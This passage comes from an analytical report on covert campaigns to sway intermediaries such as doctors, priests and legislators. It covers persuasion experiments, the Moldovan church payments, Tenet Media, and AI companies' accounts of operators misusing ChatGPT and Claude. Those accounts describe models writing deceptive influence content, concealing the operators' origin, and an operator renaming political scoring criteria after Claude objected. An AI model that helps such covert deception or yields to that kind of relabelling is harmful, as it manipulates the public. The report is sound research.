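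Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after slightly more than a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This matters little to a sponsor who wants a sermon next Sunday, but one who wants a doctor to advise patients differently for a year would have to keep returning, and each return could make the doctor suspicious.

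A sponsor also needs intermediaries to act, for example by preaching, voting or writing an article, and changing their opinions may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tried to get 14,779 people to sign real petitions, give money to charity or change their views. AI had sizeable effects on what people did, but its effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. Eight approaches designed to prompt action all prompted more of it than the approach that worked best on opinions. In a comparison with professional canvassers, AI raised donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Giving away part of a small bonus also carries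 almost no social risk, whereas a priest who speaks against his bishop's position may lose his parish.

In all these experiments, the researchers gave participants a topic to discuss. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then received one open argument about the same policy.

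The covert version moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for the single open argument. The covert assistant had few opportunities to persuade, since it raised the policy in only 3.4% of conversations and never did so with 40% of the group. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who received the arguments moved by only about 0.09 points, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the covert assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

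This result is discouraging for a company that hopes to influence the public quietly through its own chatbot. It applies less directly to a campaign aimed at intermediaries, because a sponsor with 300 names can write to each person about the topic without waiting for it to come up. The sponsor still has to get a reply and then hold the person's attention. Conversations with expert persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes, and a local leader has no reason to spend that long arguing with a stranger. No experiment has measured how often local leaders would do so.

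Warning intermediaries in advance is also an easy defence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short general warning gave participants some protection when they read it before talking with a persuasive model. A medical association or a diocese could send its members a similar warning, although people tend to forget warnings, and an intermediary who doesn't know that a machine is writing to them may not apply it.

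### Doctors who hear an argument in person

The best evidence on how well argument changes professionals' behaviour comes from doctors, because health services have long sent trained people to their workplaces to recommend changes in practice. The Cochrane review *Educational outreach visits* (2007) covered 69 randomised trials of such visits, involving more than 15,000 health professionals. In the trials that directly compared a visit with no visit, visits increased adherence to the recommended prescribing practice by a median of 4.8 percentage points. A doctor who had followed the advice half the time would then follow it about 55% of the time. The results for prescribing were consistent, with the middle half of the comparisons falling between 3.0 and 6.5 points. Results varied more for other kinds of professional behaviour, such as how doctors manage a condition, where the median was 6.0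 points and the middle half ranged from 3.6 to 16.0.

A sponsor would probably achieve less than this. The visitors were open about their purpose and recommended what the trial organisers considered good practice, so a doctor who checked their claims would usually have found support for them, whereas the literature would contradict a covert campaign against a recommended vaccine. The trials also tested human visitors. Drug companies use visits too, but often combine them with payments and meals. Still, a sponsor might consider a gain of five points across several hundred doctors worthwhile, because it would affect many patients.

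Doctors also consult one another, as they did in the Pfizer study of a new antibiotic, so even if an argument convinces one doctor, a colleague may still change that doctor's mind.

### Wrong advice from AI

Doctors increasingly consult AI themselves, and they may not notice when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors worked through six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT or ignore them, and about 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment,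 the difference was 14 points.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which radiologists did even worse. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
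|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of those images wrong.

A larger experiment, described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, suggests the opposite. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with the help of an AI tool that explained its reasoning. When the tool was wrong, its explanations reduced the public's accuracy by about 21%. Physicians' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. However, physicians who saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion deferred to it much more.

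These experiments may disagree partly because doctors saw the suggestions at different points in a case, and a doctor who opens one early has little to compare it with. There is also evidence that doctors are too suspicious of AI. Medical Economics reports that in about three-quarters of studies, people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and that trained experts do this most. Both tendencies can exist in the same doctor, who may dismiss an unsolicited message that reads like a chatbot's and still accept a wrong answer from a tool that was right in earlier cases.

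To exploit that trust, a covert sponsor would have to control a tool that doctors already use, which is far harder than writing to them. The experiments also concern diagnoses of individual cases, where the doctor wants the right answer and has no prior commitment, so they don't show that a doctor would adopt a chatbot's opinion on vaccine policy and repeat it to patients. The experiments do show that professional knowledge protects people best when they have already reached their own judgement. An intermediary may therefore be most exposed on a new subject, such as an unfamiliar treaty or a new drug.

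### Letters to American legislators

Elected officials may act against their own opinions if they think voters want them to. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes a 2020 experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, who tested whether AI could write letters that legislators would take for mail from voters. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, an early language model, then produced new letters based on them. The researchers emailed 32,398 letters, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

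*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. Response rates were nearly identical on gun control and health. The AI-written emails had a slightly higher response rate on education, though the difference could be due to chance. They had lower rates on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, by no more than about four percentage points.

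The students were not constituents of the legislators they wrote to, so both kinds of email were invented. The experiment therefore shows that a model from 2020 could nearly match students, but not that it could match real voters. A reply may also be only a standard letter from an assistant. Kreps and Kriner reasonably treat a reply as a sign that the office found the email credible, but they did not measure whether any legislator changed their view of public opinion or their vote.

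Legislators explained afterwards how they recognised fakes. One email came from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. Others mentioned nothing specific about the district, and some legislators represented so few people that an unfamiliar name was enough. Current models would rarely mismatch a name and a description in this way, and they could take local detail from the news. Unfamiliar names are harder to avoid, because a sponsor has to sign each letter with either an unknown name or the name of a real resident, who may later deny writing it. Village mayors and parish priests know a far larger share of the people they serve than state legislators do, so fake letters should work less well on the most local intermediaries than on regional bodies that serve millions.

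Kreps and Kriner's broader concern is that software makes letters to officials less informative. An official who received a thousand letters could once infer that many people cared enough to make the effort of writing, but now one person may have produced them all in an afternoon. Officials can turn to polls and public meetings instead, but if they ignore their mail altogether, real constituents lose a way to reach them.

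### The air-quality vote in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules meant to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters, partly through a fee. More than 20,000 public comments opposed the rules, which a district spokesperson called "an unusually high number", and the board rejected the rules 7 to 5. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* links the campaign behind the comments to industry, and reports that environmental and health advocates want officials to investigate whether much of the opposition was fake.

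Public records, corroborated by district staff, show that the comments came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times story reprinted by Government Technology. It is less certain how much of the text AI wrote. The Los Angeles Times says that the platform generated the comments, while Planning Magazine says only that it "may have helped generate" them. The difference matters less than it seems, because a resident who reads a letter written by software and agrees to send it does oppose the rules, just as people who sent the printed postcards that campaigns used to hand out held the views on them.

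Consent is therefore the more important question. *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a searchable database of the commenters' names, refers to "indications" that some names and comments were fabricated or used without people's knowledge. This is an allegation by campaigners, not the finding of an investigation, and it does not establish how many names were misused. Contacting a random sample of the people named would provide much of the answer. If 5% of the names were false, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them with a probability of about 99% (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). Some people will not respond, and others will have forgotten a form they filled in months earlier, so a few denials would not show that most of the comments were fake.

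The evidence that the emails changed the vote is the weakest part of the case. Planning Magazine writes that they swayed the decision, but the board had other reasons to vote as it did. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, published at the time, reports that members were concerned about costs to property owners and manufacturers and about the capacity of the electricity grid. Two members who opposed the rules gave similar reasons in the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* and put the total cost at $7 billion. They also cited more than 250 people who had spoken against the phase-out, and did not base their argument on the emails.

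The rules would have won a majority if two of the seven opponents had voted for them. The emails could have swayed two members, particularly if those members already had doubts and took the volume of email as evidence that voters shared them. Members' public explanations can't settle whether this happened, since a politician has little reason to admit that an email count changed their mind. The board also voted seven to four to consider milder options, so even a successful campaign of this kind may have achieved only a delay.

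## Winning intermediaries with money and favours

A sponsor can also give intermediaries a reason to act, whatever they believe, by paying them or doing them favours. The best-documented case involving clergy comes from Moldova, a country of 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine. Its main Orthodox church is a branch of the Moscow Patriarchate, the leadership of the Russian Orthodox Church, while a rival church answers to Romania. In October 2024 Moldovans voted narrowly to write the goal of joining the European Union into their constitution, and in September 2025 they elected a new parliament.

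### The trips to Moscow

Between June and October 2024, several hundred people from the Moldovan church, most of them priests, accepted free trips to Russia, according to a Reuters investigation (2025) published two days before the parliamentary election. In Radio Moldova's *Evrazia-funded pilgrimages raise election concerns* (2025), Metropolitan Vladimir, who heads the church, put the number at about 1,116 priests and laypeople.

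Father Mihai Bicu, a 39-year-old priest from northern Moldova, went to Russia in September 2024 and later described the week to Reuters. Russian church officials gave the visitors vouchers worth 10,000 roubles (about $120) to spend in church shops, and lecturers told them that Russia and Moldova must stand together against a corrupt West. On the third day, at a monastery, the group met two people in secular clothes. One of them, who called himself "Yuri", told the priests to open parish channels on Telegram, a messaging app where channels send posts to subscribers. Later that day the priests signed forms and received debit cards in their own names from Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank.

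Bicu said the organisers promised to send money once the priests were home. In return, the priests were to warn their parishioners against European integration and persuade them to vote against Moldova's pro-Western leaders in the referendum. Priests who did so would receive more. When Bicu activated his card in Moldova, he found about $1,200 in the account, more than twice the country's average monthly income.

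He kept no record of the transfer, so his word is the only evidence for the sum, but other evidence fits his account. The Moldovan news site deschide.md had already reported in August 2024 that visiting priests were coming home with empty Promsvyazbank cards and promises of up to 1,000 euros, according to IPN's *Priests being sent on 'pilgrimages' to Moscow for instruction and MIR cards*. A second priest showed Reuters his card and said that he and his wife had received more than $800 between them, though he denied that the money came with conditions. Four others said they had heard from many colleagues who received cards and money on condition that they promote pro-Russian views. Reuters could not establish how many people received cards or payments.

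The Moscow Patriarchate said in September 2024 that it was paying for the trips to help impoverished priests and strengthen fraternal ties, and that it had no political motive. IPN's *Moldovan priests' pilgrimages to Moscow are a spiritual, not political initiative* reports that the Moldovan church gave the same account in a press release and added that the returning priests denied receiving any financial aid from their hosts. The second priest's account contradicts that denial. Bicu had served in the diocesan headquarters of Archbishop Marchel, who told Reuters that the trips were simply pilgrimages and that clergy received the cards to buy religious goods at a church shop in Russia. This explains the vouchers better than it explains the money that arrived after the visitors had gone home.

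Metropolitan Vladimir acknowledged that Evrazia, a Russian organisation under EU, US and British sanctions, had funded the trips. He denied any connection with Ilan Shor, the fugitive Moldovan oligarch whom deschide.md had named as the funder. A priest who lives by selling candles and icons could sincerely have seen the trips as charity, even if the people handing out the cards wanted votes.

Reuters identified three of the hosts as political operatives linked to United Russia, President Vladimir Putin's party, partly by running facial recognition on videos of the visits. One of them, Alexander Ralnikov, replied that activists normally help with such visits and that he had received no instructions from the Russian government. But in May 2025 the Moldovan outlet Jurnal.md published recordings of Ralnikov instructing priests on a later pilgrimage, to Bethlehem. According to *Targeting the faithful*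 (2025), a study by DFRLab, a group that investigates online influence operations, he urged the priests to build political youth cells in their parishes, told them recruits must oppose European integration, and promised money and logistical support. The recordings make it hard to describe his work as apolitical, but they do not show who gave him his orders.

In August 2026 The New York Times reported that Moscow had paid hundreds of Moldovan priests to recruit voters and spread Russian narratives from the pulpit. Small Wars Journal's *What do these Orthodox priests, training camps, and vote-buying all have in common?* (2026) summarises the evidence, which includes thousands of documents and interviews with activists who took part, Moldovan security officials and Western intelligence officials. The Times gave a rough number for the payments, which Reuters had been unable to do. Many of its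 sources work for governments that oppose Russia, and the Kremlin denies any involvement in Moldovan affairs.

### Posts that the priests did not write

Between August 2024 and May 2025, 86 new Telegram channels appeared in the names of Moldovan parishes. Reuters counted about 11,500 subscribers, an average of about 134 per channel, though some people may have subscribed to several. More than three-quarters of the channels relied heavily on reposts from Sare și Lumină (Salt and Light), a national channel that does not disclose who controls it. Its messages reached more than 27,000 people in August 2025. On 18 September, 39 of the parish channels carried the same message about a "fateful choice" facing the country. Such identical wording helps investigators recognise a network.

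Some parishes did not control their own channels. The Church of St Panteleimon in the city of Bălți opened one in October 2024 with the help of an IT specialist, whom a member of the parish team described as a Russian speaker from outside Moldova. Political posts that nobody on the team had written soon appeared, and when the team deleted them, new ones replaced them. The channel's list of administrators included a stranger, whom Reuters identified as a 24-year-old Russian who had been photographed with two of the men who had hosted the priests. He denied being an administrator and said he was only helping with content because he cared about Moldova and the church.

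This arrangement lets a sponsor use the parish's name without the priest writing anything or even agreeing. The sponsor probably gets less of the priest's influence this way, because parishioners who know him may notice that a post doesn't sound like him, and he can publicly disown it.

AI seems to have played a very small part in the church campaign. The only sign of it in the reporting is a set of images from September 2025 that contrasted "Moldova with Faith" and "Moldova with Europe", for example by placing an Orthodox wedding beside a same-sex one. DFRLab judged the images seemingly AI-generated. The organisers recruited priests through church superiors, free travel, lectures and bank cards, none of which needs a language model. In a separate network of paid social media activists, trainers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT but warned them against relying on AI too much, so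 that the posts would look "organic", according to Radio Moldova.

### The election result

If the campaign aimed to remove the government, it failed. The pro-Western Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) won the September 2025 election with 50.2% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, according to International IDEA's *Moldova* (2025). Salt and Light had urged believers to follow the ballot symbol of the pro-Russian Patriotic Electoral Bloc, which came second with 24.2% and 26 seats.

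The priests may still have changed some votes. The published result doesn't show whether PAS would have done better without them, winning, for example, 51.2% instead of 50.2%. PISM's *Pro-Western PAS will Retain Independent Power after Parliamentary Elections in Moldova* (2025) reports that PAS also won eight fewer seats than it had in the previous parliament, but governing parties often lose seats for reasons unrelated to clergy.

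Several other campaigns ran at the same time. The New York Times reported a vote-buying scheme costing hundreds of millions of dollars. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) found that posts from 253 accounts in the network of paid activists had collected about 55 million views. In the other direction, the authorities excluded a pro-Russian party two days before the vote, and press exposure of the church campaign may have angered some voters into supporting PAS.

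A better test would compare how the vote changed between 2021 and 2025 in villages whose priests went to Russia and in similar villages whose priests stayed home. Even this could mislead, because the priests who went may have served places that were already turning against the government. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Why paid intermediaries are hard to control

Bicu kept the sponsor's $1,200 but did nothing in return. A few weeks after the trip, he left for the rival church because of financial and personnel decisions in his diocese, and he later told reporters the whole story.

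Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another to do something that the first cannot fully observe. Money paid in advance gives the priest no reason to preach, so the sponsor has to promise a further payment, w, and withhold it if he is caught staying silent. Let c be the trouble, guilt and loss of standing that preaching brings him, valued in money, and let d be the chance that the sponsor detects a silent priest. He gets w − c if he preaches and, on average, (1 − d)w if he doesn't, so he is better off preaching only when dw is greater than c. If w is $1,000 and c is $300, both invented figures, the sponsor would have to catch more than 30% of the priests who stay silent.

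The sponsor can easily check a Telegram channel from Moscow, but a sermon in a village church is much harder to check. This may be one reason the organisers asked for channels, even though a priest's spoken word probably carries more weight with his parishioners. Allegations against Anton Usov, a Russian political activist, suggest that the sponsor also tried to monitor what happened in the parishes. The Council of the European Union sanctioned him in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/1357* (2026), accusing him of surveying priests about their political loyalty, making financial help conditional on compliance and requiring "loyalty photos" of parish gatherings. These are the Council's stated reasons for the sanctions, and no court tested them as part of that decision. The photos would show that people came, but not what the priest told them.

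Checking on recruits creates evidence. An unhappy priest can show a journalist the surveys, photographs and bank cards, and a large campaign will include some priests who are unhappy. If each of 300 recruits independently had a 1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk would be about 95% (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). Recruits can also be undercover journalists. Some joined the paid activist network, even though its managers could check work with little effort by using Telegram bots to assign tasks and collect links to finished posts, which determined each person's pay. One of the journalists filmed a coordinator on the phone asking for money from Moscow to pay "my people their salaries", according to the BBC's *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe*.

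Language models could make it easier to check what priests preach, since software can transcribe and read hundreds of sermons in a day. Nothing published about Moldova suggests that anyone did this. Someone would still have to record the sermons, and a priest could still talk to a reporter.

Exposure can also cut recruitment short. After deschide.md published its first report, at least six priests who had just landed in Moscow flew home, according to press reports that IPN relayed. Others still made the trip, including Bicu, who went the following month. Pressure from superiors may partly explain this. Deschide.md alleged that senior clergy in several dioceses were recruiting the travellers, and Bicu's own superiors had told him he would be going.

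### Tenet Media

Sponsors can try to reduce the control problem by placing their own staff close to the people they pay. In September 2024, US federal prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to launder money and to evade the law on registering foreign agents. Prosecutors allege that the two channelled nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which news outlets identified as Tenet Media. The company published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. According to the indictment, it posted nearly 2,000 videos, which received more than 16 million views on YouTube.

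The alleged scheme had two layers of intermediaries, the company's founders and the commentators they paid. According to the indictment, the founders knew their backers were Russian, while two of the commentators were told the money came from a wealthy European banker, who did not exist. One commentator's contract was worth $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus. Several commentators said afterwards that they had been deceived and had kept full control over what they said.

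Prosecutors say RT staff edited and posted videos and asked for particular subjects. After gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, one of the RT employees allegedly asked for coverage that blamed Ukraine and the United States, and a founder replied that one of the commentators was happy to provide it. Another time, a producer complained that a video looked like "overt shilling", then agreed to post it. If these accounts are accurate, the sponsor had much more say over individual videos than the organisers in Moldova had over individual sermons, and paid far more per person.

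These are all still allegations. The two RT employees were at large when prosecutors unsealed the indictment, which did not charge the company, its founders or its commentators. RT responded to the indictment with mockery.

### Israeli-funded outreach to American churches

In September 2025 a newly formed American firm, Show Faith by Works, registered with the US Justice Department as working for the Israeli government. Its filing described a campaign worth about $3.2 million to improve Israel's standing among American Christians. The plans included outreach to pastors, a travelling exhibition about the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, and geofencing, which here meant sending advertisements to phones that had been on the grounds of large churches and Christian colleges in California, Arizona, Nevada and Colorado.

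The filing is good evidence of who was paying and what the firm offered to do, but it does not show that the firm did everything it offered, or that any pastor accepted money or changed a sermon. Unlike the Moldovan campaign, this one has a sponsor named on the public record. But few churchgoers read Justice Department filings, so whether a congregation knows who is behind a message still depends largely on what its pastor and the advertisements disclose.

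In a filing for a separate Israeli-funded contract from the same month, another American firm, Clock Tower X, disclosed that its work would include websites designed to influence chatbots' answers. A pastor who asks a chatbot for background on a sermon could then receive the sponsor's framing without hearing from the sponsor, although the filing does not show that the technique works.

### Chinese cultivation of state and local officials

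Favours can also build up over years without anyone asking for a specific return. In July 2022, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned state and local leaders that the Chinese government cultivated them partly to use them as advocates for its interests in Washington. A 2023 Associated Press investigation of Utah, where legislators had taken trips to China for years, found that China's advocates in the state had helped to delay or block measures that Beijing disliked and to win friendly resolutions from the legislature. The investigation did not show that the legislators had broken the law. Many of them wanted trade for Utah and may have acted the same way without the trips.

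The most prominent criminal case concerns Linda Sun, who worked for New York governors Andrew Cuomo and Kathy Hochul and became Hochul's deputy chief of staff. In September 2024 prosecutors charged her with acting as an undisclosed agent of the Chinese government. They alleged that she kept Taiwanese representatives away from the governor and shaped official statements to suit Beijing. In return, they said, her family received benefits including millions of dollars in business for her husband, Chris Hu, and salted ducks prepared by a Chinese official's chef. Sun and Hu pleaded not guilty, and her lawyers argued that she had been doing her job of working with Asian American communities.

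Their first trial ended in a mistrial in December 2025 because the jury could not agree on any of the counts, so it did not settle whether Sun acted for China. Prosecutors said they would try the couple again. More generally, when an official accepts a gift and later does something that pleases the giver, proving that the gift was the reason requires evidence of what they agreed or what the official was thinking.

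In a less famous case, Yaoning Sun, a Californian not known to be related to Linda Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government. He had earlier worked on the campaign of a candidate who won a city council seat in southern California. His plea does not establish that the Chinese government controlled how anyone on the council voted.

### What payments do to doctors' prescribing

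Researchers can measure the effect of favours best in medicine, because US law requires drug companies to report their payments to doctors, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, records what those doctors prescribe. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) used data on almost 280,000 physicians to study four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Nearly all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who received a single meal linked to one of the drugs prescribed it more often, relative to its alternatives, than doctors who received none.

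The final column below shows what each difference would mean if doctors who received no meal chose the drug for 5% of the relevant prescriptions, a figure used only for illustration.

| Drug | Used for | Odds of prescribing it after one meal, relative to none | Share of prescriptions, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | High cholesterol | 1.18 | 5.8% |
| Olmesartan | High blood pressure | 1.52 | 7.4% |
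| Nebivolol | High blood pressure | 1.70 | 8.2% |
| Desvenlafaxine | Depression | 2.18 | 10.3% |

These figures do not show that a meal doubled any doctor's prescribing, because the prescribing may have led to the meal. Sales representatives have good reason to visit doctors who already like a drug, and those doctors may be happier to accept the invitation. Collecting more studies of the same kind cannot remove this problem. *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* (2021), a review by Mitchell and colleagues, found a positive association in 30 of 36 studies and mixed results in the other six, but companies that chose their targets well would produce the same pattern.

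Following the same doctors over time is more informative. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) compared each doctor's use of a drug before and after a payment from its maker. Prescribing rose in the months just after the payment. Paid and unpaid doctors had similar prescribing trends beforehand, which makes it less likely that companies simply picked doctors whose use was already growing.

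Other evidence comes from restricting favours. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin et al., 2017) examined 19 teaching hospitals that restricted visits and gifts from sales representatives, and compared more than 2,000 of their doctors with similar doctors elsewhere. The promoted drugs' share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 percentage points from an average of 19.3%, a relative drop of about 9%. This estimate of the effect is more believable than most of the differences in the table. However, the restrictions covered sales visits as well as gifts, so part of the drop may come from doctors hearing fewer arguments for the drugs.

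Payments to doctors also affect colleagues who receive none. Agha and Zeltzer (2022), in *Drug Diffusion through Peer Networks*, found that makers of new blood thinners directed payments to well-connected physicians, and that prescribing then rose among those physicians' colleagues too. They estimated that payments increased the use of these drugs by 23%, with about a quarter of the increase coming through colleagues. Van den Bulte and Lilien had warned that the effects of marketing can be mistaken for doctors influencing one another, but here marketing appears to work partly through that influence.

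A covert sponsor could not count on similar results with clergy or mayors. The doctors were choosing among approved medicines, often with little risk to their reputations, while a priest who tells people how to vote may divide his parish. Drug companies can also monitor their intermediaries much more easily, because they can buy pharmacy data showing what individual doctors prescribe. They do not need to ask for photographs, and they can see whether a doctor who accepted the lunch went on to prescribe differently.

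## Deceiving and impersonating intermediaries

A paid intermediary can expose the sponsor, as Father Bicu did in Moldova, but a deceived one may have little to reveal. Deception takes three main forms. A sponsor can set up a front organisation that looks independent and use it to hire people who don't know whom they are working for. It can write to an institution as an invented journalist or a real education authority to get it to act on the message. Or it can impersonate a trusted person and talk to that person's contacts, without having to win the person over.

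Most of the evidence on recent cases comes from the AI companies whose models the operators used. These companies can read what an operator typed, including reports boasting to superiors, but they see much less of what happened afterwards. Many of the results below are therefore known only from the operators' own claims.

### False fronts

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that the company named "Dark Clark" after an invented manager, Mia Clark. The operators ran the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation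 With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used Mia Clark's name to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research by these employees.

OpenAI concluded that the researchers worked in good faith and "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". The operators also claimed in memos that the researchers interviewed experts. If so, the researchers unknowingly deceived those experts.

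It is unclear how studies of the Indian diaspora served the operation's main aim of damaging Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators may have been building a respectable name to use later. ChatGPT contributed little to the centre's output. The operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

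Russian operators had run a similar scheme before language models were widely available. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the newer scheme to a 2020 operation that posed as an independent news outlet and had links to the Internet Research Agency. That outlet was Peace Data, a website whose invented editors paid real freelance journalists, some of them American, to write articles. Facebook and Twitter removed its accounts in September 2020, when its Facebook pages had about 14,000 followers. The editors' portraits were AI-generated, but people wrote the articles. In both cases, the operators paid ordinary wages for competent local work and lied about who the employer was.

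The International Burke Institute, a supposed "expert community" in Israel, used experts' names without hiring them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the listed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration policy, carried the name of an Australian food scientist. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list included at least three of its current or former experts and that none of them had heard of the institute.

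The copied research made the institute's site look serious, while the site's own "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments promoting the site, and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI's models did not write the articles. Most posts drew few views. Related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but only some mentioned the institute. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine what they knew.

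The institute used the listed experts' reputations to deceive its readers. The experts were not intermediaries in the usual sense, because they never passed anything on. This tactic is cheaper than paying researchers but easier to expose, since anyone could have emailed one of the experts to check.

A third false front targeted diplomats. Anthropic linked it with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The operator set up a non-governmental organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and published state-written human rights reports in its name. The operator also borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group and used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write complete testimony for two named people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. On the operator's instructions, neither speech mentioned the UAE. The operation also produced files on UN experts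 who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

Anthropic's account is unclear about whether the testimony was delivered. In its overview of the year's cases, the company refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience. It is also uncertain whether the two speakers knew who had written their words. If they did, they were witting intermediaries, and only their listeners were deceived.

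The same operator compiled detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. Anthropic could not confirm that these files reached the officials they were meant for. There is no evidence that the operator approached any of the legislators or changed a vote.

Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, was the false front with the most regular audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded it in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking operator in the city gave Claude topics and talking points favourable to Russia and hostile to France, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that read like the work of a local journalist. The national broadcaster also aired the operator's material in exchange for places on a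 Russian state training programme for journalists.

The operator also used Claude to manage the staff. Claude drafted contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", scored employees' articles, and recommended whom to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued the scoring. A station manager with this system can check every script, which the organisers in Moldova could not easily do with priests' sermons.

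Anyone who signed such a contract would have known that Russia had an interest in the station, so the operation mainly deceived listeners. Anthropic confirmed that the station broadcast the operation's content daily, but not how many people heard or believed it. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

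### False identities that got institutions to act

In May 2026 the Dark Clark operators also emailed schools from a fake address in the name of Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту*, a second-hand account, describes an order for a 10- to 15-minute event honouring three Ukrainian political figures on an invented "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity". The materials featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom some Ukrainians admire for seeking independence. Many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

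The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent back photographs. The number of schools comes only from the operators, but NPR found that a Peruvian outlet, *Extra*, had reported on one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

This worked because the journalists were reporting a real event. A reporter who called the school to check would have heard that it took place, and would have had no reason to suspect Russia. The teachers had little reason for suspicion either, because education authorities often send schools instructions and this one asked for only fifteen minutes. The influence came from holding an official position, as it sometimes did in Decatur, and an operator who forges an official email can use that influence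 without knowing anyone at the school.

According to BlackSeaNews, the fraud came to light only two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy made an enquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. A head teacher could have stopped it on the first day by phoning the real authority.

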